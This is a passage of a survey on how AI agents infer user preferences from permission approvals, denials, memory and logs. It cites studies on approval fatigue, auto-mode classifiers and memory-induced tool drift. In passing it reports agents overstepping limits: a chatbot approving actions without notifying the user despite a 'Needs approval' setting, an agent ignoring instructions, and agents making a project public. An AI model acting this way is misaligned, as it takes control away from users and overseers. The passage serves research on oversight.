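Here φ is the list of features for the chosen action in its situation, y is the feedback, b is the default score after costs, and σ² is the assumed noise in the feedback. Λ records how much evidence there is about each feature, and h records the direction of that evidence. The estimate of the user's preferences is μ = Λ⁻¹h.

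The simplest case has one feature for each action, a default score of zero, σ² = 1 and a starting value of 1 for Λ. An approval counts as +1 and a denial as −1. The estimate for an action is then

(approvals − denials) / (records + 1)

with a standard deviation of 1/√(records + 1). For the developer's log, this gives:

| Action | Verdicts | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit code | 15 approvals | 0.94 | 0.25 |
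| Push to a side branch | 1 approval | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Push to the main branch | 2 denials | −0.67 | 0.58 |

FABLE chooses between actions by Thompson sampling, the method of random draws described earlier for tools A and B. With the figures in this table, the main branch would get a higher draw than the side branch about one time in ten, so an agent that had twice been denied a push to the main branch would still sometimes try one and find out whether the user now approved.

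To prevent this, FABLE removes prohibited actions before it draws any values. Jin and colleagues point out that a large penalty would not be enough, because the agent could still choose a prohibited action after an unusually high draw. The list of prohibited actions has to come from outside FABLE, so someone still has to decide whether the developer's two denials amount to a prohibition.

The test closest to learning from tool feedback had 20 questions. FABLE was supposed to search the web for the ten that needed current information, such as the latest version of Python, and answer directly the ten that asked for stable facts, such as the freezing point of water. It received +1 for each right choice and −1 for each wrong one. It chose correctly 18 times, including on all of the last ten questions, while a copy that never updated chose correctly 14 times.

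A difference of four questions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). The researchers also took the feedback from labels they had fixed in advance and told FABLE which kind of question it was facing. The test shows that the update rule moves the estimates in the right direction, which the formula already implies.

A larger test used simulated customer service, with 240 conversations for each version of the system. The researchers assigned one of two preferred styles, either short replies that begin with the result or fuller explanations. They calculated the feedback with a formula, based mostly on whether the agent completed the task and partly on how well its replies matched the assigned style.

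| Version | Match with preferred style (0 to 1) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without FABLE | 0.435 | 60.8% |
| FABLE, learning from feedback only | 0.553 | 58.3% |
| FABLE, told the preference but not learning | 0.693 | 62.5% |
| FABLE, told the preference and learning | 0.717 | 62.5% |

Telling FABLE the preference at the start helped far more than feedback did. Once it had been told, learning added 0.024, with a 95% interval from 0.003 to 0.045. The differences in the number of completed tasks between the full system and the other versions could all be due to chance. FABLE had only 20 tasks to learn from in each series, so feedback might matter more over a longer period, or when users can't describe what they want.

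None of FABLE's tests used feedback from real users. Some relied on 20 invented personas and one invented mathematics student. Jin and colleagues also prove a limit on regret, the total feedback that FABLE loses by not always choosing the best permitted action. The limit grows roughly in proportion to d^(3/2)√n, where d is the number of features and n the number of actions taken, so the average loss per action shrinks towards zero as n grows. However, one version of FABLE has 254 features. Even ignoring constant factors, n would have to reach about four million before the limit on its average loss fell below the largest loss that a single action can cause. The proof therefore offers no useful guarantee for a log of 40 records.

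### Who decides, and what happens in doubtful cases

| System | What it learns from | What makes the decision | What happens when it is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIPHER | Edits to drafts | The language model, with the inferred preference in its context | It writes the draft anyway and the user edits it |
| Wu and colleagues' predictor | Past permission decisions | A language model that predicts the user's answer | It can leave the request to the user |
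| Hedwig | Approvals, denials and corrections | Fixed rules, then a classifier; the language model can also ask | It acts and reports in the middle range, and asks when the score is low |
| FABLE | A score for each completed action | A fixed filter, then a small policy model | It sometimes tries the less certain option |

CIPHER can safely guess because a bad draft does no harm until someone sends it. FABLE's occasional experiments are also harmless when it is choosing between a long reply and a short one. Neither approach suits an action that the user can't reverse. For those actions, the agent needs to follow a fixed rule or ask the user first.

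A language model can use the wording of a correction and make some sense of a request unlike any in the log, but it may ignore what it has read, as Claude Code ignored two of its instructions. A classifier applies the same weights every time, and a person can inspect them, but it uses only the features its designers chose. If the developer denied the pushes because a release was due that week, and none of Hedwig's 13 features records release dates, the classifier can't learn the reason however many denials it receives. A fixed rule is the most dependable of the three, but it covers only the cases its writer anticipated.

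How a system handles uncertain requests also affects what it can learn next. If it asks the user, it gets a new approval or denial, but if it lets the action run without asking, it gets no feedback unless the user notices and objects. Wrongly refusing a request without telling the user is the hardest mistake to correct, because the user may never find out that the agent requested something they would have allowed. A system that decides most requests on its own should therefore still ask the user about a few of them, including some that it would have refused.

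After the second denial, the developer's agent would have done best to ask whether pushes to the main branch are always off limits. If the developer says yes, the program can store a fixed rule and stop estimating. If the developer says "only until the release", the agent learns when the restriction ends, which it could not have learned from further denials.

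## How much does an approval or a denial reveal about what the user wants?

The systems in the previous section learn from what users accept and refuse. But a user who clicks "approve" may have read the command and wanted it, or may have clicked without looking. A denial is usually deliberate, but it doesn't include the user's reason.

### How often people approve

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts.

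An answer that is nearly always the same can't reveal much. If users approve with probability p, the average answer carries at most

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits of information, where one bit is what you learn from the toss of a fair coin. This gives 0.19 bits for a permission prompt and 0.96 for a plan, so a verdict on one plan could reveal about as much as verdicts on five separate commands.

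Most of what a coding agent asks to do is routine, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out whether people notice the exceptions, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though the dangerous command never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

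Anthropic published these figures to justify its upcoming switch to "auto mode" as the default on several of its plans. In this mode, a classifier reviews actions instead of the user, and Anthropic reports that the classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't risking their own projects, so they may have been less careful than developers are with their own code. Anthropic also doesn't report how many testers saw the dangerous prompt late in a session, so the 5% could be imprecise.

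Evidence from outside the company shows a similar pattern, though the cause is less clear. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents during 2025. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that someone checks before it is added to the shared code. The reviewers approved 27.9% of the agents' pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of pull requests written by people fell in the same projects over the same months, so a general increase in leniency doesn't explain the rise.

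The reviewers may have been right to approve more, because the agents received updates during the study and may have written better code. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. Better code would also explain the shorter reviews, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to write. While 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so.

Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity, which build agents, have named approval fatigue as a central weakness of asking users to approve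 every action.

### What one verdict is worth

Bayes' rule gives a rough measure of how much a verdict should change an agent's estimate. It multiplies the odds that a request was acceptable by

P(verdict if acceptable) / P(verdict if not acceptable)

Suppose users approve 97% of ordinary requests and, like the testers, 86.4% of dangerous ones. An approval then multiplies the odds that the request was acceptable by 0.97/0.864, or about 1.12. A denial multiplies the odds that it was not acceptable by 0.136/0.03, or about 4.5. If verdicts on the same kind of request are independent, about 13 approvals balance one denial, because 1.123¹³ ≈ 4.5.

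The balance changes over a long session:

| Point in the session | Dangerous requests refused | Effect of an approval | Effect of a denial | Approvals that balance one denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 13.6% | × 1.12 | × 4.5 | 13 |
| Early | 17% | × 1.17 | × 5.7 | 11 |
| After 50 or more prompts | 5% | × 1.02 | × 1.7 | 25 |

The last row assumes that tired users still refuse 3% of ordinary requests. If they refuse fewer, each denial reveals more about what they want.

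These numbers are only illustrative, because the 97% comes from customers doing their own work and the 86.4% from paid testers. How much a denial reveals depends heavily on how many ordinary requests the testers would have refused, which Anthropic doesn't report. If they would have refused 1%, a denial would multiply the odds by 13.6, but if they would have refused 5%, it would multiply them by only 2.7.

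Repeated clicks are also not independent. A developer who approves commits out of habit will approve the fifteenth for the same reason as the fourteenth. Statisticians often estimate how many independent observations a set of n related ones is worth with the formula

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two of them. If ρ is 0.5, the developer's 15 approved commits are worth about two independent approvals. At that correlation, no number of further approvals would be worth more than two. The two denied pushes may overlap in the same way, if the developer refused both for one reason.

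The calculation also treats "acceptable" as "not dangerous", which is narrower than what the user wants. If 100 of 10,000 requests were dangerous, then at the rates above users would refuse about 14 of the dangerous requests and 297 of the others, so more than 95% of denials would be of harmless actions. Some of those denials would be mistakes, but in many cases the user probably wanted the agent to use a different file or tool, or to act at a different time. A denial is therefore weak evidence that an action was dangerous, and probably better evidence that this user didn't want it.

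### The same requests under three systems

Recording how the same people respond to wanted and unwanted requests avoids mixing two groups. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people who don't work in software to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond what the person had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

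One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and asked the person about the rest, including all seven actions the person had not requested. The third group first set a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approved each action | A model reviewed first | Set standing rules |
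|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The first group approved 94.1% of the required actions and 40.3% of the unrequested ones. At these rates, an approval multiplies the odds that the task required the action by about 2.3, and a denial multiplies the odds that it didn't by about 10. About three independent approvals therefore balance one denial, compared with 13 under Anthropic's figures. People supervising an everyday task, with 18 decisions and a plain description of each, seem to give much more informative answers than testers clicking through shell commands. But Yan's unrequested actions were also easier to judge than a technical command, and not all of them were unwanted. In the first group, 30 of 34 people approved a call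 to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 7 approved a public post about the trip.

The group with standing rules did worst at blocking unrequested actions, mainly because 114 of the 140 rules they set only required the assistant to ask, and people usually agreed when asked. A person had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

The approval rate in that group is high partly because anyone who had chosen "never" for a category no longer received prompts about it, so the people who remained were probably more willing to say yes. But this can't explain the low blocking rate, which includes everything that the "never" rules stopped. Yan estimates the difference from the first group at 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 32. The smaller difference from the second group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.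 Yan also added people to the standing-rules group after the random assignment had ended, though the result was similar without them.

Before the simulated day began, all participants said how they would want the assistant to handle examples of unrequested actions. People in the standing-rules group later received 56 prompts about actions for which they had answered "never", and they approved 24. Yan couldn't determine whether they had reconsidered the particular case or approved it without thinking. A program that learned from the approvals would reach the opposite conclusion about those 24 actions from one that learned from the earlier answers.

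### What developers say they consider

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about how they decide on permission requests. Of the 107 who answered the survey's permission questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default.

| Consideration | Share of the 107 |
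|---|---|
| More likely to allow read-only access | 98.1% |
| More likely to allow an action in an isolated environment | 82.2% |
| More likely to allow access with clear limits | 81.3% |
| More likely to allow an action when they trust the tool or its vendor | 57.0% |
| Less likely to allow deletion of files | 69.2% |
| Less likely to allow an action that doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never allow access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
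| Would never allow full administrator access | 56.1% |

Several of these considerations depend on the situation rather than the action. A developer might let an agent delete files in a disposable copy of a project but refuse the same command in the original. A log that stores only the command and the decision would contain one approval and one denial with nothing to explain the difference, which is one reason to record the situation as well.

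About a third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another approved requests in a rush to finish something. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect fatigue or a deadline. This applies to any system that counts past approvals, including Hedwig and the permission predictor that Wu and colleagues built.

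Reduced attention is sometimes reasonable. In the same survey, 31.8% said they watch an agent less closely once it has performed reliably. A run of approvals could come from well-founded trust or from boredom, and the log would look the same. Recording how long the user took to answer and whether they opened the details would help, although neither proves that they understood the request.

The survey relies on self-reports, and people probably overstate how carefully they read. Its respondents also came from the researchers' own contacts and online communities, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

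### Refusing an action or refusing an approach

Because an agent usually tries another approach after a denial, the user may not know whether the refusal had its intended effect. One interviewee had refused several requests from Codex while fixing a bug. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals.

Salerno and colleagues argue that tools should let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. A "deny" button records both the same way. If the developer in the example objects only to the main branch, a side branch is a good alternative, but if the developer doesn't want to share the code with anyone yet, pushing it to a side branch repeats the mistake.

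Users reject plans much more often than prompts, perhaps partly because a plan lets them object to the approach before the agent has chosen any particular command. Plans may also be easier to read than shell commands, or users may treat a rejection as a request for changes. Anthropic's figures don't separate these explanations.

### Five rules that fit the same log

The developer's log shows that they approved a push to a side branch and denied two pushes to the main branch. Suppose all three requests came in the week before a release, and no colleague had reviewed any of the code. At least five rules would produce exactly these verdicts, but they differ in what they allow the agent to do next.

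| Rule | Reviewed code to main this week? | Unreviewed code to main after the release? | Unreviewed code to another shared branch this week? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never push to main | No | No | Yes |
| Don't push to main until the release is out | No | Yes | Yes |
| Push to main only after a colleague's review | Yes | No | Yes |
| Never push to any branch that others build from | No | No | No |
| Those two changes had faults; other pushes are fine | Yes | Yes | Yes |

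All five rules predict all three verdicts, so by Bayes' rule the log doesn't change how likely they are relative to one another. If the developer also refused to let a different, sound change go to main in the same week, that would rule out the last rule but wouldn't help the agent choose among the other four. For that, the agent needs a verdict on a case where their predictions differ, or an answer to a question about such a case.

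Each column in the table is such a question. No two rows have the same answers, so the three questions together identify the rule. Asking whether pushes to main are always off limits, as suggested earlier, would usually be quicker, because the developer can name any condition in the answer. A plain "yes" leaves the first and fourth rules, which the agent can tell apart by asking about other shared branches.

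The agent doesn't have to ask straight away. If it has more unreviewed code to publish this week, it can use a side branch, which all five rules allow. It should ask when the answer would change what it does, for instance when the release is out and a push to main would be useful. Waiting also saves the developer from questions about cases that may never come up.

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a system that asks the user to choose a permission rule when no existing rule covers a tool call. The options vary in scope, such as reading one file or reading everything in the project folder, and ConLeash stores the user's choice. In a study with 16 people, participants granted these limited, lasting permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted lasting permission for a whole tool under the usual permission prompt. Fifteen preferred ConLeash.

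ConLeash describes each action by the source, destination and sensitivity of the information involved, and by what the action does to that information. This would let the developer distinguish reading from writing, or a local folder from an outside server. ConLeash can't represent a release date or a colleague's review, so it couldn't offer the second or third rule in the table. The developer would need to state those rules in words.

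In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and found two that turn a user's decision into a lasting policy without letting the user prevent or undo the change. They point out that this assumes a single decision holds in all later circumstances. Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after granting it.

An approval, like a denial, can cover less than it seems to. The one approved push might mean that the user allows pushes to any side branch, only to that branch, or only for that piece of work. Anthropic examined risky actions that its auto-mode classifier had wrongly allowed, and found that the classifier had usually identified the risk. It allowed the actions because it treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent to everything the new action would affect.

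### What automatic approval does to the log

Many users no longer approve or deny each shell command, the text commands that a coding agent uses to run programs. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allows some of these commands without a prompt, and Anthropic says the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of the rules were very broad. 62% of users had switched permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

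After a user clicks "don't ask again", the system approves later actions of that kind automatically. Those actions keep appearing in the log, but nobody has considered whether the user still wants them. If a program counts each record as a new approval by the user, its estimate of confidence in that preference will rise without any new evidence.

Suppose the developer has approved 15 commits and then lets the agent commit without asking. The estimate used earlier for tools gives a 94% chance that the developer would approve the next commit. After 185 automatic commits, a program that counts all 200 records as approvals would put the chance at 99.5%. If its threshold for acting alone was 99%, it would now be above that threshold only because it counted the agent's own decisions as the developer's approvals.

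Automatic approval also hides changes and exceptions in what the user wants. Suppose a user would refuse 30 of 1,000 requests. A program automatically approves the 900 that look safest, including nine the user would have refused, and the user judges the other 100, refusing 21. The log is then missing nine denials, which would have taught the program the most because it failed to predict them. Leaving out the automatic approvals doesn't fully repair the log, because the remaining 100 requests are unusually doubtful. The user approved 79% of them but would have approved 97% of all 1,000.

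A program can limit the damage by recording who or what made each decision, as Cowork's export does, and learning only from the human ones. This depends on the agent reporting its automatic decisions accurately. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that the Claude chatbot sometimes approved an action by itself, such as creating an email draft, without notifying the user, even though the user's setting was "Needs approval".

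Asking the developer about a random 5% of the 185 automatic commits would also help. It would add about nine judgements to the log, enough to reveal a complete change of mind but not a rare exception. Fewer prompts won't necessarily make the user read each one more carefully, though. In Yan's experiment, the group with standing rules saw fewer prompts about unrequested actions than the group with a model reviewer, and approved a larger share of those it saw.

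Yan suggests asking users to confirm a rule instead of one more action. For example, after the user approves several messages to the same recipient, the assistant could propose messaging that recipient without asking, while still asking about new recipients. The answer would be a judgement about the rule, which separate approvals don't provide, however many there are. For actions that the user can reverse, Yan also suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. That would save clicks, but a countdown that runs out is even weaker evidence of what the user wants than a reflexive approval, because the user may not have been at the screen.

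## When should a learned preference apply to a new situation?

Suppose the developer confirms the rule behind the denied pushes: unreviewed code goes to a side branch, not to main. The agent still has to work out whether the rule applies to another project, a colleague who uses the same agent, a push next year, or an urgent fix at midnight.

| Question of scope | If the agent applies the rule too widely | If it applies the rule too narrowly |
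|---|---|---|
| Which tasks? | It avoids the main branch in the developer's private hobby project | It publishes the same unreviewed code through a different tool |
| Which users? | It sends a colleague's code to side branches for no reason | The developer has to repeat the rule from a second account |
| For how long? | It still avoids main after the team has stopped doing reviews | It drops the rule as soon as the current release is out |
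| With what exceptions? | It waits for a review while the team's website is down | It treats every small repair as an emergency and pushes it to main unreviewed |

An agent can't tell directly from its past records whether a learned preference applies to a new situation, because the records don't include that situation, so it has to infer the answer from the records it has.

### Filling in a choice that the log doesn't contain

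A user has booked a cheap restaurant, visited a free attraction and rented a compact car. The user now asks for a flight and doesn't mention a class. No flight appears in the log, but economy is a sensible guess.

Yoon, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling*, tested whether agents make this inference. They distinguish details that specify what the user wants, such as a destination or date, from details that specify how, such as a price range or seat class. The first kind changes with every request, but the second often reflects a lasting preference that the user may never have stated.

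Their benchmark, MPT, contains 4,695 requests paired with 459 histories of about 15 sessions each. The team assembled the histories from existing dialogue collections and gave each one a dominant preference, such as low cost, energy saving or travelling alone. The right value for the missing detail appears several times in some histories, once in others, and never in the hardest cases.

PREFINE keeps a short written hypothesis about the user. After each session, a model proposes a new version and a second prompt checks it against the whole history. The hypothesis passes if the evidence supports it, it is general enough to reuse, an agent could act on it, and it fits the user's behaviour over time. If it fails, the model revises it up to five times. In one example, "prefers compact cars" fails because it rests on a single session and only restates what the user chose, while "prefers budget-friendly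 options" passes because it also fits the earlier sessions. The agent reads the accepted hypothesis with every later request.

The table gives average scores for five models on requests with no other details, such as "Book a flight for my trip." The score, F1, runs from 0 to 100. It falls when the agent leaves out a correct value and when it adds a wrong one.

| What the agent reads | Value appears repeatedly | Value appears once | Value never appears | Average |
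|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole history | 49.2 | 39.2 | 17.5 | 35.3 |
| Similar passages from the history | 31.4 | 30.4 | 15.2 | 25.7 |
| Mem0 | 40.8 | 37.3 | 15.7 | 31.3 |
| LangMem | 44.6 | 43.0 | 16.5 | 34.7 |
| A-MEM, a system of linked notes | 64.0 | 55.6 | 13.4 | 44.3 |
| PREFINE | 77.6 | 71.7 | 32.3 | 60.6 |

Retrieving similar passages worked worse than showing the agent the whole history. A request for a flight has little in common with a remark about a restaurant, so a similarity search probably misses the relevant evidence, much as it missed the nut allergy when a user asked for macarons. But when the request came with a few lines of conversation that supplied other details, such as the route, every retrieval method beat the whole history on average. In that setting, PREFINE scored 73.6, compared with 58.2 for the whole history.

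Most of the improvement came from checking the hypotheses. In a comparison averaged over three of the models, models given the whole history scored 29.7 on the bare requests, and those given checked hypotheses scored 57.9. Unsupported generalisations about the user were worse than none, as unchecked hypotheses scored 21.5 and rewriting them five times without a check lowered the score to 13.4.

PREFINE's advantage on values that never appear is less reliable. It held for all five models when GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote the hypotheses, but when Gemma 4 12B wrote them, three of the five did worse than they had with the whole history. Conflicting evidence also lowered PREFINE's score. When the history included some expensive choices among the cheap ones, it scored only 17.4 on these values, against 12.3 for the whole history.

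A larger concern is that the benchmark's correct answers assume a preference carries over from one kind of purchase to another. For a value that never appears in the history, the benchmark takes the answer from a table in which Yoon and colleagues grouped cheap restaurants, compact cars and economy flights under "low cost". People who checked the groupings for cost agreed with them 89.7% of the time. This shows that people see economy as the cheap option, but it doesn't show that those who eat cheaply also fly economy. Someone might save on meals to afford a better seat.

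### How a preference can fade

MPT assumes that a user's preference stays the same throughout the history. Real preferences change, and old records then point the wrong way.

*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats memory as a set of beliefs about the user that later evidence can revise. In its opening example, a user has repeatedly rejected Penfolds wine and now asks for a bottle without naming a brand. An agent that retrieves parts of the history, such as past purchases and one bad review, orders the wrong wine or none. HabitusMem instead gives the agent the belief that the user likes mid-priced, layered reds and rejects Penfolds.

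The theory behind it is Bayesian. For a preference with a few possible states z, it can be written as

b_t(z) ∝ p(o_t | z) × Σ p(z | z′) b_{t−1}(z′)

Here b_t(z) is the probability of state z after interaction t. The sum adjusts the previous probabilities for the chance that the preference has changed since. The factor p(o_t | z) is the probability of the latest interaction, o_t, if the state is z.

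Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user who dislikes a brand rejects it 90% of the time, and any other user rejects it 30% of the time. Suppose also that a user's taste has a 5% chance of changing, in either direction, between one request and the next.

| Event | Probability that the user dislikes the brand |
|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 50% |
| First rejection | 75% |
| Second rejection | 89% |
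| Third rejection | 94% |
| Then ten requests that don't involve wine | 65% |
| Or instead, the user accepts a bottle at the next request | 56% |

The probability falls during the ten unrelated requests because the user may have changed. A single acceptance lowers it even more. However, if the bottle was a present for a friend, it is weak evidence of the user's own taste and should hardly affect the estimate.

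How quickly a preference fades has to depend on what kind of preference it is. A taste in wine may change over a year, but a nut allergy usually doesn't, and a ban on pushing to main shouldn't expire just because the agent has had no code to push for a while. A restriction that lasts until a release should end when the release happens, even if the developer repeated it recently.

HabitusMem doesn't calculate any of these probabilities. A language model reads the log and writes each belief as one line with four fields:

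| Field | An example for the developer's agent |
|---|---|
| Claim | The developer doesn't want unreviewed code on the main branch |
| Evidence | Denials on 3 and 5 March; a rule confirmed on 6 March |
| Scope | The team's shared project |
| Status | Active |

The evidence field cites messages from the log, so the agent can see whether a claim rests on one remark or several. The field contains no score, and the model weakens a belief by changing its status to "superseded" when a newer preference has replaced it, or to "retracted" when the user has asked the agent to stop using it.

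The same model reads the current request along with the history, so it can select which beliefs to pass on. For a dinner order, it would include the user's bland diet and the hospital where the user works late shifts. It would leave out a vegetarian preference that applies only to meals with the user's partner, and a request for oat milk that applied to only one delivery. It writes the memory from the log for each request, so an error in an earlier version doesn't carry over.

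Lu and colleagues used data from 799 invented users to fine-tune the model that writes the beliefs. The agent that reads the beliefs stays frozen, and neither model is trained on data about the current user. They tested two agents on 5,000 multiple-choice questions from PersonaMem-v2, which require knowledge of a user's preferences, and on 771 tasks from VitaBench 2.0, in which the agent orders deliveries or books travel.

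| What the agent reads | Questions, Qwen | Questions, DeepSeek | Tasks solved in all four attempts, Qwen | Tasks solved in all four attempts, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best other memory system | 48.9% | 43.8% | 10.0% | 9.3% |
| HabitusMem | 53.7% | 48.4% | 13.1% | 12.8% |
| The full history | 56.9% | 52–53% | 13.0% | 11.0% |

HabitusMem did better than the other memory systems but answered fewer questions correctly than an agent with the full history. However, it reduces what the agent reads from nearly 32,000 tokens to about 515. The writing model still processes around 7,000 tokens for each request, which takes about 17 seconds on one graphics processor.

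Most of the gain on the questions came from selecting beliefs to suit the request. When the researchers hid the request from the writing model, accuracy fell to about 40% with Qwen and 34% with DeepSeek. The evidence that the separate fields help is weaker. A version that wrote plain sentences instead scored only 1.3 and 1.9 points lower on the questions, and with Qwen it solved 17.3% of tasks in all four attempts, compared with 13.1% for the version with fields.

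### Preferences the user has withdrawn

An agent may apply an outdated preference even when its memory records the change. Lu and colleagues wrote short histories on ten topics and changed one element at a time. Qwen and DeepSeek each answered nine of the ten questions correctly when a newer preference had replaced an older one. When the user had withdrawn a preference without replacing it, Qwen answered one correctly and DeepSeek two, although the memory marked the preference as retracted every time.

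DeepSeek also had trouble with conditions. When a preference applied only if the user was with a partner, and the question was about an evening alone, Qwen answered all ten questions correctly and DeepSeek answered two. With plain sentences instead of fields, Qwen answered seven correctly. There are only ten questions of each kind, but the failures on withdrawn preferences are too consistent to be due to chance.

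Lu and colleagues argue for keeping a withdrawn preference in memory with a label. In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to forget a love of modernist architecture and later asks for buildings to study. With the labelled record, the agent recognised and rejected three suggestions that brought up the preference in different words. But the record also puts the preference back in the agent's context, where it may influence the answer.

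It would probably be safer for a program to act on the status. If the developer's restriction ended with the release, the program can leave it out of the context from then on, so the agent doesn't have to read both the rule and its cancellation. The program could keep the old record elsewhere as history.

### Habits that carry over into unrelated work

A preference can be current and accurate but irrelevant to the task. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied how remarks about a user's private habits in an agent's memory affect its professional work. In one scenario, an agent merging a large product catalogue chooses a "quick" check of the data when its memory mentions that the user skims novels, but a "comprehensive" one without that memory.

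The MemDrift benchmark has 105 scenarios in fields such as healthcare, finance and software. Each involves one of five user traits: impatience, thrift, a taste for simplicity, comfort with risk, or self-reliance. The agent makes the same tool call with no memories of the user's habits, with five or six neutral memories, and with five or six that reveal the trait. The researchers repeated this five times per scenario.

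The degradation rate is the share of important settings for which the agent chose a worse value with the memories than without them. The important settings in each tool, and which of their values counted as worse, were decided in advance. In the catalogue example, the agent checked the data and searched for duplicates less thoroughly with the memories, but it still saved a backup copy, so the rate was two out of three.

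| Model | Neutral memories | Memories that reveal the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8% | 66% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 83% |

These rates describe a worst case. Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote each scenario up to four times to make the effect on GPT-5.2 as large as possible. Dabas and colleagues caution that the results don't show how often this happens to real users. All eight models date from March 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

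Some of the effect came from shared vocabulary, such as the word "quick" in both a memory and a tool's settings. To remove this overlap, the researchers gave each scenario memories of the same trait from a different scenario, with no words in common. The gap between trait and neutral memories shrank only from 74 to 63 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but from 43 to 18 for GPT-5.4.

The drift also persisted when Mem0 and two other memory systems decided what to store from a conversation. These systems often dropped the personal setting and kept the habit as a general instruction. A remark about skimming novels can then become "prefers quick checks", and the agent has no way to tell that it was about novels. (The simulated user in these conversations was trying to plant the habit, so this is again close to a worst case.)

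Experiments on Llama 3.3 suggest that the model responds to such a memory much as it would to a direct instruction. Dabas and colleagues compared the model's internal activity (the numbers it computes while processing text) when it was given memories of a trait and when it was instructed to act on that trait. Both shifted the activity in the same direction. When the researchers shifted the activity in the opposite direction, the model chose the correct value again in 49 of 66 cases.

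Real tools have settings that could drift in this way. A model scanned 6,062 publicly listed tools and flagged 608 as vulnerable. The researchers copied 50 of the flagged tools into their test environment and caused drift in 42, compared with 3 of 50 tools that the scan hadn't flagged. In one case, memories of a user who was relaxed about risk led the agent to make a new software project public instead of private, which would have exposed code subject to health-privacy law.

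### Filtering out irrelevant memories

Dabas and colleagues told the model to judge each memory's relevance and ignore the irrelevant ones. This lowered GPT-5.4's degradation rate from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% seen with neutral memories.

They also put a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, in front of the agent to filter out irrelevant memories. It removed every harmful memory in MemDrift, where private habits and professional tasks are easy to tell apart. They then tested it on 50 harder cases. In one, a memory that the user follows the philosopher Peter Singer's ethics is relevant to meal planning because it implies that the user is vegetarian. Across these cases, the filter kept only 61.0% of the relevant memories and let through 10.3% of the irrelevant ones.

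A filter strict enough to stop the drift may therefore also discard the indirect evidence that PREFINE relies on. For important settings, taking the choice away from the model is more dependable. If a company always wants a full check before a merge, its program can set this itself, so that the agent's memory can't affect it.

Outsiders can also plant false records in an agent's memory.

### When two users disagree

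Yoon, Lu, Dabas and their colleagues all tested agents with one user each, so their experiments don't show whose preference an agent should follow when it has several users. But a simple calculation shows why the agent shouldn't pool those users' approvals and rejections.

Suppose that the developer has denied both requests to push to main, while a colleague has approved eight. The estimate used earlier for tools, (approvals + 1) / (verdicts + 2), gives:

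| Verdicts counted | Estimated chance of approval |
|---|---|
| The developer's | 1/4 = 25% |
| The colleague's | 9/10 = 90% |
| Everyone's | 9/12 = 75% |

The pooled figure doesn't reflect either person's preferences. A program that acts without asking when the figure exceeds 70% would push the developer's code to main because another user approves of such pushes, even though the developer rejected this both times. The most active user would have the most influence on the figure. Recording the user in the log avoids these problems, as long as the program keeps a separate estimate for each user.

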